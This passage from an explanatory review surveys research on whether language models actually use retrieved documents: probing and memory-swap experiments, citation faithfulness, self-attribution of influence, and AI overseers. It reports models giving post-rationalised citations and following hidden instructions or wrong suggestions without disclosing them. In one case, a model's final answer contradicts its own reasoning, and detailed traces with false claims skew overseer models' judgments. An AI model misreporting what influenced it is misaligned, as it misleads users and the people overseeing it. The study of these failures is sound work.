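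At the disclosure's own tokens, the highest-ranked risk word had a median rank of about 80 in 2,000-token documents, 52 at 32,000 tokens and 67 at 128,000, out of a vocabulary of more than 120,000. The risk features were also equally active at every length. These results and the perfect recall make it very unlikely that the model failed to read the disclosure.

At the last position, neither tool found any trace of the disclosure at any document length, even at 2,000 tokens, where the disclosure did affect the recommendation. The model calculates its recommendation from the numbers at the last position, so at 2,000 tokens those numbers must have differed between filings with and without the disclosure, and both tools missed the difference. Liu and Liu accept that their tools can detect only certain kinds of content. Since the tools also found nothing at 128,000 tokens, we can't tell whether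 the disclosure failed to reach the last position there or reached it but had little effect.

The J-lens found one change at the last position as documents grew longer. The best-ranked of the three possible recommendations fell from a median rank of 68 at 2,000 tokens to 533 at 128,000. The fall was the same with and without the disclosure, so the added length made the model's pending answer harder to read.

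### Why decodable information may go unused

A probe shows what a researcher can extract from a model's internal state, which may be much more than the model uses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes the availability of information from its causal use.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models a word to remember under one label, then filler text and a second word under another label, and asked for the first word. When Qwen2.5-3B gave the wrong word, a probe of the final-layer state that produced this answer still recovered the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

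Researchers can then delete the information that the probe found and see whether the answer changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes earlier work that did this by removing the direction a probe reads, meaning the combination of numbers it responds to. But a model can store the same information in more than one combination. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that removing one direction does not remove the information the probe read, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model made no use of it.

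Liu and Liu's first interventions ran into this difficulty. They removed the risk-related directions from the disclosure's tokens at one layer, and the recommendation changed no more than when they removed random directions. They acknowledge that later layers may have rebuilt what the deletion removed. They also took the difference that the disclosure made at the last position in short documents and added it at the last position in long ones, which had no effect either. Their more informative experiments changed a whole memory at once.

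### Swapping the running state

The filings with and without the disclosure differed in only one paragraph. Liu and Liu ran the model on each filing up to the end of that paragraph and saved its attention record and running state. They then combined the attention record from one filing with the running state from the other, had the model process the rest of the document, and measured how strongly it favoured selling over buying.

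The table shows the disclosure's average influence on this score in 2,000-token documents. The second row is the original influence minus the 0.124 that disappeared in the swap.

| Where the model's memory contained the disclosure | Influence | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Attention record and running state | 0.191 | 100% |
| Attention record only | 0.067 | 35% |
| Running state only | 0.085 | 44% |

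Removing the disclosure from the running state eliminated about two-thirds of its influence, even though the model could still retrieve it through attention. For a filing that did not contain the disclosure, adding it only to the running state reproduced nearly half of its influence.

Combining memories from two documents could disturb the model regardless of their content. To test this, Liu and Liu ran a sham control, swapping the running states of two filings that both had neutral paragraphs. The swap moved the score by an average of 0.046 in absolute terms, more than half of the recreated effect, but the shifts went in both directions and their signed average was only 0.008. The real removal had a larger effect than the sham in eleven of the twelve companies (p = 0.002), so the disturbance can't explain the recreated effect. One company responded to neither swap. The experiment also used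 one neutral paragraph per company instead of the usual five.

### Blocking attention to the passage

Attention has many separate units called heads, each of which can attend to different tokens. Liu and Liu found several heads that attended to the disclosure more than to a neutral paragraph in the same place. Blocking only those heads did not weaken the disclosure's effect, presumably because other heads could serve the same function.

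The researchers then blocked every attention head's access to the disclosure, which lowered the score for all twelve companies. Blocking access to the neutral paragraph in the matching filing had almost no effect. After subtracting that control effect, they found that the block removed 44% to 48% of the disclosure's influence, depending on whether it covered attention from only the final question or from all the text after the disclosure.

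Liu and Liu report that another sham control failed. They blocked access to a stretch of irrelevant text, which should have made little difference. The average change was small, but its 95% interval ran from about −1 to +0.9, while the disclosure's whole influence in these runs was 0.22. For some companies, hiding the irrelevant text moved the score by several units. Liu and Liu base their estimate on the neutral paragraph, which is a closer match because it occupies the same place in the document.

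That is a reasonable choice, but the failure shows that blocking attention can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the disclosure. The estimate also seems less stable than the narrow range of 44% to 48% suggests. Blocking all heads from the final question lowered the score by 0.092 in the later set of runs, but by 0.054 in an earlier set, with an interval that included zero.

### Why the shares need not add up

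The running state appears to account for 65% of the influence and attention for another 44% to 48%, which makes more than 100%. The table above helps explain how this can happen. The disclosure had an influence of 0.067 through the attention record alone and 0.085 through the running state alone, which together make 0.152. The remaining 0.039 appeared only when both memories contained the disclosure. Removing it from either one eliminates this shared part, so adding the two losses counts it twice. (With twelve companies, the size of the shared part is itself uncertain.)

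Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, show one way the two memories work together, in which the running-state layers determine what attention looks up. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. They then copied the last-position output of the block of running-state layers just before the attention layer that first finds the answer, moving it from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another. In 99% of cases, the model gave the value for the first prompt's key, although the second prompt's text had not changed.

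Replacing a running state can therefore also remove influence that attention would have carried. However, when Zeng and colleagues deleted the block's output, the model still answered every question correctly, because later attention layers made up for the loss. The problem of backup causes thus also occurs inside the model. The measured shares of two routes add up to zero if each route is sufficient, and to 200% if both are necessary, because removing either one then eliminates the whole effect. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that earlier work on attention heads similarly found that the effects of several interventions were not necessarily additive.

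### What changes in a long document

Liu and Liu ran the swaps and the blocking only on 2,000-token documents, where the disclosure still affected the recommendation. These experiments show how the disclosure reaches the judgment at that length, but not which route fails at 128,000 tokens.

The evidence from long documents is weaker. The head that attended most selectively to the disclosure gave it 1.5% of its attention at 2,000 tokens and 0.06% at 128,000, a 25-fold fall. Other selective heads showed similar or larger falls, in this model and in Llama 3.1. But attention in the longer document is spread over 64 times as many tokens, so we would expect a large fall from dilution alone. Blocking the selective heads also had no clear effect even in short documents, so their attention is a poor measure of the disclosure's influence.

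Liu and Liu also tried to restore the effect by replacing the selective heads' output in the long document with their output from the short one. This raised the sell score by 0.206 when the short document contained the disclosure and by 0.184 when it did not. The difference of 0.022 was not clearly distinguishable from zero, so nearly all of the increase came from replacing the output, not from the disclosure.

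The experiments suggest why a model can still recall information that doesn't influence its recommendation. Unlike a request for a buy, hold or sell recommendation, a recall question names the covenant or settlement, which gives attention something specific to look up, as Liu and Liu point out.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, produced a small-scale example of the gap between retrieving information and using it. They gave two models of three and four billion parameters the instruction "Answer only in French", then kept only one of each model's two memories, the attention record or the running state, before asking a question. With only the attention record, the models could say the requested language was French but answered ordinary questions in English. With only the running state, they usually answered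 in the right language but could not retrieve exact items from a list.

Discarding a memory is an unnatural change, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the memories of two complete prompts. In at least 99% of the answers, the facts came from the prompt that supplied the attention record and the language came from the prompt that supplied the running state. If investment advice worked the same way, an overcrowded running state would weaken a disclosure's influence without impairing recall. But the separation can't be that complete for financial evidence, because blocking attention also removed much of the disclosure's effect.

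### Old and new answers, layer by layer

Walters and colleagues studied a different failure, where a model repeats a footballer's former club even though the player's current Wikipedia page is in the prompt. They gave three models a short fact sheet with the old club in its first line, asked which club the player was at, and started the answer with words such as "Anthony Gordon plays for". In one version, the prompt also included the Wikipedia page. The researchers then ranked the old and current clubs at each layer using the J-lens and a simpler tool, the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's numbers into word scores as though that layer were the last.

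When Qwen3 8B answered correctly, the new club moved ahead of the old one in the upper layers and stayed ahead. When the model failed, the new club also led at first, but the old one overtook it near the end. The same crossover occurred in gpt-oss-20b. In Gemma 4 31B's failures, the old club rose first and stayed ahead. The table shows the median logit-lens ranks one layer before the end.

| Model | Correct answers: new club | Correct answers: old club | Failures: new club | Failures: old club |
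|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1 | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 | 47 | 134 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 | over 3,000 | 69 | 5 |

There were only 13 failures for Qwen, 34 for gpt-oss and 9 for Gemma. The ranks are approximate because the researchers tracked the first token of each distinctive word in a club's name, while the models often began their answers with formatting or a generic word such as "FC". This may be partly why neither club ranks near the top in gpt-oss's failures.

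The fact sheet also named the old club, so the page was competing with another statement in the prompt as well as with anything the model remembered. The crossover may therefore not be due only to the model's memory overriding the page. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes a memory mechanism of this kind from earlier research, in which some parts of a model overwrite the context with parametric knowledge.

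Walters and colleagues observed the layers but did not change the new club's score partway through, so we don't know whether its early lead influenced the answer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) intervened in four small models that had learned conflicting facts in training. Replacing a layer's attention output changed the answer most often in the last few layers. This makes it more plausible that answers compete in the late layers, although the conflict was between two facts learned in training rather than between a learned fact and a web page.

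### Lost on the way or outweighed?

Neither study supports the idea that the model fails to read the information. In the filings, the disclosure remains readable inside the model at its own position. In the football questions, adding the Wikipedia page raises the new club's score even when the model answers with the old club.

Liu and Liu conclude that the model fails to transmit the information but that its ability to judge is intact. Their swapping and blocking experiments make this plausible, but they have not shown it in the long documents where the failure occurs. Their probe results would also fit a failure to weight the information correctly. Their best evidence against a weighting failure comes from a change to the workflow, which a later section covers.

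The football results look more like a weighting failure, because support for the new club reaches the position where the model answers but is outweighed by support for the old club. But the support for the new club is also weaker in failures. In logit lens readings, the page raised the new club's score in the upper layers only 30% to 39% as much as in correct answers. It also lowered the old club's score much less, and in Gemma hardly at all. Poor transmission and too little weight may therefore both contribute, and observation alone can't separate their effects.

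The information may lose its effect at different stages in the two tasks, because nothing else in the filing directly contradicted the disclosure, whereas the Wikipedia page contradicted another line of the prompt.

Both studies looked inside open models with between 8 and 31 billion parameters, because outside researchers can't inspect or edit the internal states of commercial models such as Claude or GPT. Several of the supporting experiments used smaller models. Liu and Liu's swaps also need a model with a running state. They blocked attention in Llama 3.1, which has no running state, and the recommendation moved in the expected direction for only seven of the twelve companies. The disclosure already had little effect on that model, so the test could not show how much of the effect passed through attention.

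## Can citations or the model's own account show what it used?

Most people who use an assistant can't rerun it with a page removed or inspect its layers. They see the answer and its citations, and they can ask the model what the answer depended on.

### A citation can support a claim without being its source

When a cited page supports a claim, readers may take the citation as a sign that the model got the claim from that page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) separate these two properties in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, a paper on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document was also in the context and had a causal effect on the statement.

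The earlier citation for Shannon's birth date is correct, but it is faithful only if Claude took the date from the page. Wallat and colleagues call a citation post-rationalised when the model already had the answer from training and then found a document that matched it.

When someone is checking a fact, it hardly matters whether the assistant used the source it cites. If the school's assistant gives the dates of the heater recall and cites the regulator's notice, the purchasing manager can open the notice and confirm the dates, wherever the assistant got them. Faithfulness matters when the manager infers something about the assistant, such as that a worse notice would have changed its advice. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the faithfulness of citations as a "critical, unverified assumption".

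### Moving a citation with four words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, an open 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model first answered a question from five documents. The researchers then took a short phrase for which it had cited one document, added the phrase to the end of another, and asked again. For example, adding "Emperor penguin" to a document gives no information about which penguin is the largest, so a model that then cites that document for the phrase is probably just matching words.

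In the reruns where the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time when the researchers had picked that document at random, 55% when the model had already cited the document for something else, and 57% when the document was relevant but uncited.

The last figure is a share of the altered documents, although the paper's abstract presents it as "up to 57% of the citations". It measures how easily an added phrase attracts a citation, so we can't conclude that 57% of the model's ordinary citations were post-rationalised. The researchers also didn't rerun the model without the added phrase for comparison.

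Khan and Bhuyan (2026) made that comparison in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* using Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and now old model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the context.

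The citation followed the added words for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on other web pages. The paper summarises the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, which fits two of the three sets. The comparison rate was zero because, without the added words, the model's input was identical to the original and its output was generated without randomness.

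The comparison matters more for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. Without the added phrase, the model cited such a document somewhere in its answer 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen documents that it cited. With the phrase, it did so in 79% to 90% of its new answers, which is therefore not strong evidence of post-rationalisation by itself. When the researchers counted only citations for the claim in question, the phrase raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

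Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the cartoon summary could count as following the instructions, because the summary did contain the claim once they had added the words, and the model was prompted to answer only from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this interpretation fits.

The test also doesn't show where the original answer came from. The model may have read Ledger's name in the article and cited it faithfully the first time. The test does show that the citation can change while the answer stays the same, so the citation alone is weak evidence of the answer's source. Deleting the Ledger article would test its influence more directly, but a model that knows the film would probably still name Ledger.

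Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None had a clearly lower rate of moved citations, and one had a rate 3 percentage points higher on the web-page questions. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, so it can't rule out a small improvement. The agents' training did not directly reward faithful citations.

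### Pages without credit

An assistant can also retrieve a page and not cite it. The attribution gap is the number of pages in its search log minus the number it cites. In about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025, Google's Gemini models gave no citations 92% of the time. Perplexity's Sonar models typically listed about ten pages and left about five uncited. OpenAI's GPT-4o models had almost no gap, but this may be because their logs left out uncited pages.

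These products are old, and the gap measures at most how many pages the assistant accessed without citing. A page in the log may have gone uncited because it didn't influence the answer. Only a removal test could show whether the assistant used the pages it didn't cite.

Even when two pages contain the same fact, the assistant may credit one much more than the other. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, saved the searches of an agent built on GPT-5.4 and found 113 pairs in which both documents supported the same required fact. They wrote two versions of one document in each pair, one in continuous prose and one with headings, lists or a table. They then restored the saved conversation with one version in place, turned live search off, and had the model write only the final answer again.

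Answers cited the structured version of a document 0.50 more times on average than the prose version (95% interval 0.20 to 0.84), while the total number of citations did not increase. One page about passport validity received no citations as prose and three or four with the structured layout. Answers were 4.5 percentage points more likely to cite the structured version at all, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, so the effect could be zero.

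The two versions contained the same facts but differed somewhat in wording, so layout may not explain the whole effect. In a separate test, Selvam and Ghosh kept every word of the prose and made each sentence a list item. The model was then more likely to cite the document across all pairs, but less likely in a repeated subset.

They also found that the agent cited 85% of documents that first appeared at the top of a search and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth place. When they swapped the two documents in a pair, the higher position raised the chance of a citation by only 7.9 points, and by zero in a second set of pairs. Most swaps moved a document fewer than four places, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 42-point difference between first and fifth place. Part of that difference may exist because search engines tend to put better documents first.

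Rerunning the model with no changes reversed 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a document. Anyone comparing the citations in two answers therefore needs to know how much citations vary between identical runs, and the same applies to comparing recommendations. Selvam and Ghosh measured only which documents the model cited, not which ones influenced its answers.

### Asking the model what mattered

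Zhou and colleagues tested whether models can state which supplied information their answers depended on, an ability they call self-attribution. In October 2026, they gave eleven frontier models (the leading commercial models and some of their cheaper versions) 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. The user suggested an answer and added "but I'm really not sure". On the last line of its reply, the model had to name any supplied information its answer depended on, or write "none".

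The researchers used the rule described earlier, with four reruns, to decide whether each suggestion was influential. An accurate model names all the suggestions that changed its answers and no others. Nine of the eleven models named influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. The other two did so more often, but also named many suggestions that had made no difference.

| Model | Named when influential | Named when not influential | Balanced accuracy |
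|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the two kinds of case:

balanced accuracy = (share of influential information named + share of non-influential information left out) ÷ 2

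For GPT-5.5, this is (0.55 + 0.77) ÷ 2, or 0.66. A model that always answers "none", always names the suggestion, or guesses at random gets 0.50. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because influential suggestions were rare. Claude Opus 5.5 had 126 influential cases in about 3,400 replies, so always answering "none" would have made it about 96% accurate.

Models seldom followed a wrong suggestion, but when they did, they usually didn't disclose it. Depending on the model, wrong suggestions changed the answer on 0.6% to 5.9% of trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% of questions about misconceptions. The researchers also checked the rest of the reply in up to 100 influential cases per model where the final line named nothing, and found a disclosure in at most 3% of them.

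The results may not carry over to retrieved documents, because Zhou and colleagues did not test the frontier models on search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro named an influential user suggestion in 8% of cases, but named an influential answer key in its standing instructions in 92%. Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model given no further training, never named influential suggestions in a smaller test, but named tool outputs in 94% of cases where they were influential and 49% of cases where they were not. When material looks like a search result, a model may therefore overstate that material's influence rather than understate it.

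### Training on the results of reruns

A model may give a poor account of what it used because it has never had to learn what its answers depend on. Zhou and colleagues taught this with a method called CREDIT, which uses counterfactual tests. The model answers a question with some supplied information, and the same four reruns show whether that information influenced the answer. Software corrects only the line of the reply that names what the model relied on, and the researchers then train the model on its own corrected replies.

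On a test set of 105 questions, this training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. The share of influential suggestions it failed to name fell from 100% to 14%, while the share of non-influential ones it wrongly named rose from 1% to 14%. When the researchers shuffled the corrected lines among the training examples, the score stayed at 0.50, so the improvement came from the results of the reruns and not merely from learning the format.

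However, part of the score is easy to get, because a model that repeats a wrong suggestion has usually been influenced by it. A rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scores between 0.76 and 0.89 for the three main models. On the larger question set, this rule beat one of the trained models by 0.87 to 0.80. A better test includes only answers that match the suggestion, where the rule is no better than chance. On this test, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77.

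The researchers also trained the model's reasoning, which users in this experiment did not see. When a suggestion influenced the answer, they inserted a sentence into the reasoning acknowledging this. After this training, the reasoning identified influential suggestions with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the final line's accuracy stayed at 0.50.

One possible reason was that the training examples kept the model's original final lines, which often read "none" even when the suggestion had mattered. The researchers tested this by repeating the training without teaching the model to reproduce that line. The reasoning scored 0.73, but the final line still scored 0.50 and named none of 52 influential suggestions. The model apparently kept answering "none" as it had before the training, even when its reasoning acknowledged the influence.

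The model's reasoning and its final line can also contradict each other after the more successful training. One question asked whom Ramón Mercader assassinated, and a tag before the question gave the false answer Fidel Castro. The model answered Leon Trotsky all four times without the tag, but Castro with it. The draft line in its reasoning named the tag, but the final line read "none". Among replies with such a draft, the final line contradicted it in 26% after training, compared with 2% before. An auditor who reads only the reasoning can therefore get a different account from the one the user receives.

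### Suggestions, search results and hidden notes

The full method trained models on user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The table shows Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on the test questions, which include three kinds of information not used in training.

| Kind of information | Untrained | Trained on suggestions only | Trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
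| User's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Tag attached to the question (unseen) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| User who claims expertise (unseen) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the standing instructions (unseen) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting the influence of tools. It had learned to name the user's suggestion or nothing, so when a tool output changed its answer, it usually wrote "none". Broader training helped with two of the three kinds of influence not seen in training, but the gain for tags fell from 0.24 to 0.04 when the researchers reworded the tags.

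Training barely improved how often the model named notes in its standing instructions. In one version, the note stated an answer. The trained model followed wrong notes almost every time, but named the note in only 2% of the cases where it influenced the answer. An assistant could likewise follow a company's hidden instructions about which products to favour without mentioning them.

Real searches also return several sources, which may disagree. When the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.75. When the influential piece was an answer from another AI, the trained Qwen models named it only 8% to 9% of the time.

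Across suggestions and the other kinds of information in the table, the trained Qwen3-8B was wrong in about one reply in six. In nearly all the false credits that annotators examined, the information agreed with the answer the model would have given anyway, yet the model wrote that it "would not have given this answer without it". A confident counterfactual claim like this could mislead a user more than an ordinary citation.

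Zhou and colleagues regard rerunning the model as the reference standard and recommend using self-attributions to complement it in high-stakes settings. A trained self-attribution takes less computation because it comes with the answer, while their rerun test needs four extra answers for each piece of information. They tested only questions with short answers, so it is unknown whether the training would help a model explain a heater recommendation.

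### Can an outside reader do better?

Someone else could read the conversation and judge what influenced the answer, perhaps with tools that look inside the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) using CHIVE, a system in which an AI agent finds unexpected behaviour in a model and edits the prompt to discover its cause.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain code in which randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", which suggests a range from the smaller number to the larger. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model gave the wrong range in only 1 of 30 replies.

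The researchers collected many such edits, some with large effects and some with little or none. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs, Claude could also use one of three tools that read the target model's internal numbers: an activation oracle, which answers questions about them; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words; or a sparse autoencoder, which Liu and Liu also used.

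None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the predictor, and with another target model. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were already in the conversation given to the predictor. The predictor needed the causal link between them, which the natural-language autoencoder's output included for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

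The researchers allowed only tools that read the model's state, because changing the prompt or the internal numbers would amount to running the experiment, or something close to it. The result is therefore not evidence against swapping or blocking parts of a model's memory, as Liu and Liu did. We also don't know how much better any tool that only reads the state could have done, since some effects may be unpredictable without a test. Anthropic uses similar tools in the safety reports it publishes with new models. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools' output should "only be treated as suggestive evidence".

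They also trained two Qwen models to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Both improved greatly on new cases, predicting about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. To test whether a model has private knowledge of itself, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own.

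A model's account may be accurate because the model has learned what usually influences similar answers. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the model introspects. Among answers that agreed with a suggestion, software that saw only the question and the suggestion could partly predict whether the suggestion had influenced the answer. It scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the trained model's own statement raised the score to 0.87, so the statement contained some further information.

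### Showing the trace to an AI overseer

Companies increasingly use a second model, an overseer, to check the first model's work. They may show the overseer a trace, which is an account of the steps the first model took. A detailed trace might make the overseer too trusting. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with 19 restaurant requests. The overseer saw the request, the candidate restaurants, some customer reviews and a recommendation, then had to accept or reject the recommendation. When the recommendation was bad, the reviews always included the evidence against it.

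The researchers varied only the trace and the labels on the reviews. Each of the five overseers judged every request with no trace, with a short summary, with a detailed list of checks, and with a list that also included a claim that one requirement had been re-examined. For bad recommendations, that claim was false. The researchers wrote all the traces from templates, so the traces contained claims of care but no additional evidence.

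Overseers rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations with every kind of trace. But the share of good recommendations that they wrongly rejected rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with either of the two longest. For each model, with no labels showing which restaurant a review described, the shares were:

| Overseer | No trace | Trace with the extra claim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% |
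| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 30% |

The increases for the two Claude models could be due to chance. Labelling each review with its restaurant reduced wrongful rejections by all five models. With the last kind of trace, Qwen's rate fell from 96% to 65%. Even with labels, longer traces made the three open models reject more good work. Qwen reported about the same average confidence when it rejected a good recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it accepted one (94.9).

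The overseers judged whether a recommendation was right, not whether a particular review had influenced it. They could also detect every error from the reviews, so the experiment can't show whether a trace would keep them from noticing a less obvious one. Checking for neglected evidence is harder, because the school assistant's trace could list the recall notice as "checked" whether or not the notice affected the advice. We could measure how well overseers detect this neglect by showing them traces from runs where a removal test has already shown whether the notice changed the advice.

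## What makes a model use what it has retrieved?

If a removal test shows that the school's assistant neglects recall notices, its developer could change what the model sees just before it recommends a heater, add rules to the harness, or train the model differently. Researchers have tried all three, but many measured only whether the model got more answers right. Accuracy can rise without retrieved facts having more influence on the model's answers, so some of these remedies are better supported than others.

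### Putting the fact next to the decision

Liu and Liu measured influence directly. They tested three workflows on the twelve filings from their investment experiment, using the same base Qwen model and the same neutral paragraphs for comparison.

In extract-then-decide, software first asks the model the recall question: what the filing says about, for example, a debt covenant, including the amounts and current status. It then inserts the answer just before the request for a recommendation, with the whole filing still in the context. In the chunked workflow, the model takes notes on one part of the filing at a time and then decides from the notes alone. Verbatim repetition copies the paragraph containing the disclosure to just before the request.

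The table shows how much the disclosure changes the probability of a "sell" recommendation, in percentage points. "Before" and "after" refer to whether the unrelated text comes before or after the company's material.

| Workflow | 2,000 tokens, before | 128,000, before | 2,000, after | 128,000, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing only | +3.2 | +0.4 | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| Extract-then-decide | +12.6 | +8.5 | +11.3 | +5.5 |
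| Chunked notes | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Verbatim repetition | +0.2 | +1.3 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

With the unrelated text first, extract-then-decide kept 67% of its short-document effect at 128,000 tokens, compared with 12% for the filing alone. With the unrelated text last, it kept 49%. In the companies' complete annual reports, extract-then-decide produced an effect of 4.3 points, compared with −0.4 from reading the same reports directly.

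But with extract-then-decide, the disclosure's effect at 128,000 tokens was more than two and a half times its effect in a short filing without the workflow. If the model's original 3.2-point response was about right, the workflow makes it overreact.

The chunked notes failed because they usually left out the disclosure's facts. Liu and Liu checked the saved notes and found the facts missing from all 24 sets on 2,000-token documents, even though each document fit in a single chunk, and from 21 of 24 sets at 128,000 tokens. The model tended to copy revenue, expenses and cash from the start of each chunk until it reached the length limit, often stopping mid-sentence.

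This is a loss of access, because the disclosure was no longer in the context when the model made its recommendation. A log of the whole run would still show that the model had read the entire filing. A higher limit or an instruction to record risks might have kept the disclosure in the notes, so the result is not evidence against summaries in general.

Repeating the disclosure paragraph verbatim had little effect, even though the repeated paragraph was as close to the decision as the extracted fact. In short documents, repetition even reduced the disclosure's effect from 3.2 points to 0.2, a drop that the paper does not explain. Liu and Liu see the success of extract-then-decide as evidence that the model can weigh a disclosure properly once the information reaches the decision, but the repetition results suggest that getting it there can't be the whole problem. The form in which the model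 receives the fact also seems to matter.

### Does the model have to write the answer itself?

A model might give more weight to a fact because it has just written it down. To test this, Liu and Liu put each of five texts in the same place before the request. These are the effects at 128,000 tokens, again in percentage points.

| Text placed before the request | Unrelated text before | Unrelated text after |
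|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer to the question | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| An answer written by the researchers | +8.8 | +5.6 |
| An answer from a less capable model | +4.4 | +1.3 |
| The model's own copy of the paragraph | +4.7 | +1.8 |
| The original paragraph | +1.3 | +0.4 |

The researchers' answer worked as well as the model's own, so a company could have a separate system extract the facts. However, the weaker model's results suggest that the extraction has to be accurate.

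The five texts differ in wording, length and accuracy as well as authorship, and Liu and Liu don't claim to know which of these makes the structured answer work. The model's own copies of the original paragraph had a larger effect than the original, so they probably changed or left out something.

### What the question gives away

Asking about a covenant also suggests that somebody thinks it matters, which might make the model's answers more cautious whatever the filing contains.

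The neutral controls address the simplest version of this objection. Liu and Liu ran the filings with neutral paragraphs through the same workflow and asked the same question. Any caution caused by the question alone affects both versions, so subtracting one result from the other removes it.

The controls don't show how much weight the answer would have had without the question. The inserted answer states a risk when the disclosure is present, but when it is absent, the answer presumably says that the filing mentions no such risk, which might lead the model to judge the risk lower. The subtraction would then compare a stated risk with a stated absence of risk, which is a stronger contrast than between a risk paragraph and a neutral one. This could partly explain why the effect was so large even in short documents.

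Repeating the paragraph also marks it as important but had little effect, so a hint of importance is not enough. A better test would ask about a trivial fact, such as the renewal date of an office lease, and see whether the recommendation changes. Running the severity ladder with extract-then-decide would show whether the model still distinguishes a near-default from a nearly harmless covenant.

The practical problem is more serious because a developer wouldn't know in advance which fact matters, whereas the researchers had put it there themselves. A developer could give the school's assistant a standard list of questions, such as whether a regulator has recalled the product, but the list would cover only the risks someone had thought of. It would also put many answers next to the decision, where each might weaken the effect of the others, and the experiment tested only one answer at a time.

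### More reasoning

Liu and Liu tested extended reasoning on a different model, the commercial qwen3.8-max. Low-effort reasoning lowered the disclosure's effect on the stated probability of default from 6.1 percentage points to 1.9 at 2,000 tokens, and from 3.1 to 2.2 at 128,000. At the highest reasoning setting, the effect was 2.0 points at 2,000 tokens and 0.2 at 128,000.

So reasoning did not restore the disclosure's influence in long documents, and it reduced that influence in short ones. The reduction may not be a fault, because a model that works out how much room a company has under its covenant could reasonably conclude that default within a year is unlikely. We can't compare this result directly with those from the other workflows, which used the base Qwen model and a different measure. These experiments don't show whether extract-then-decide would help qwen3.8-max.

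### Refusing an answer until the model has read something

A harness can enforce some steps that a model tends to skip. Under Roh and Han's READ-GATE rule, if GPT-5 mini answered without opening any passage, the harness rejected the answer and prompted the model to read one of the search results.

The rule raised accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points on the questions where the model had previously opened nothing. Over all questions, accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.8% on HotpotQA, from 64.4% to 69.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 34.2% to 43.6% on MuSiQue.

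To test whether the model needed only the passage's text or also had to open the passage itself, Roh and Han had the harness add the top-ranked passage to the conversation whenever the rule would have rejected an answer. Accuracy changed by −0.1, −7.4 and +3.9 points on the three sets, much less than with the rule. In a further test on 500 MuSiQue questions, accuracy rose 8.2 points with the rule and 5.2 points when the passage was presented as though a tool had returned it. They suggest that the act of reading helps in itself, but they don't claim to have isolated the mechanism.

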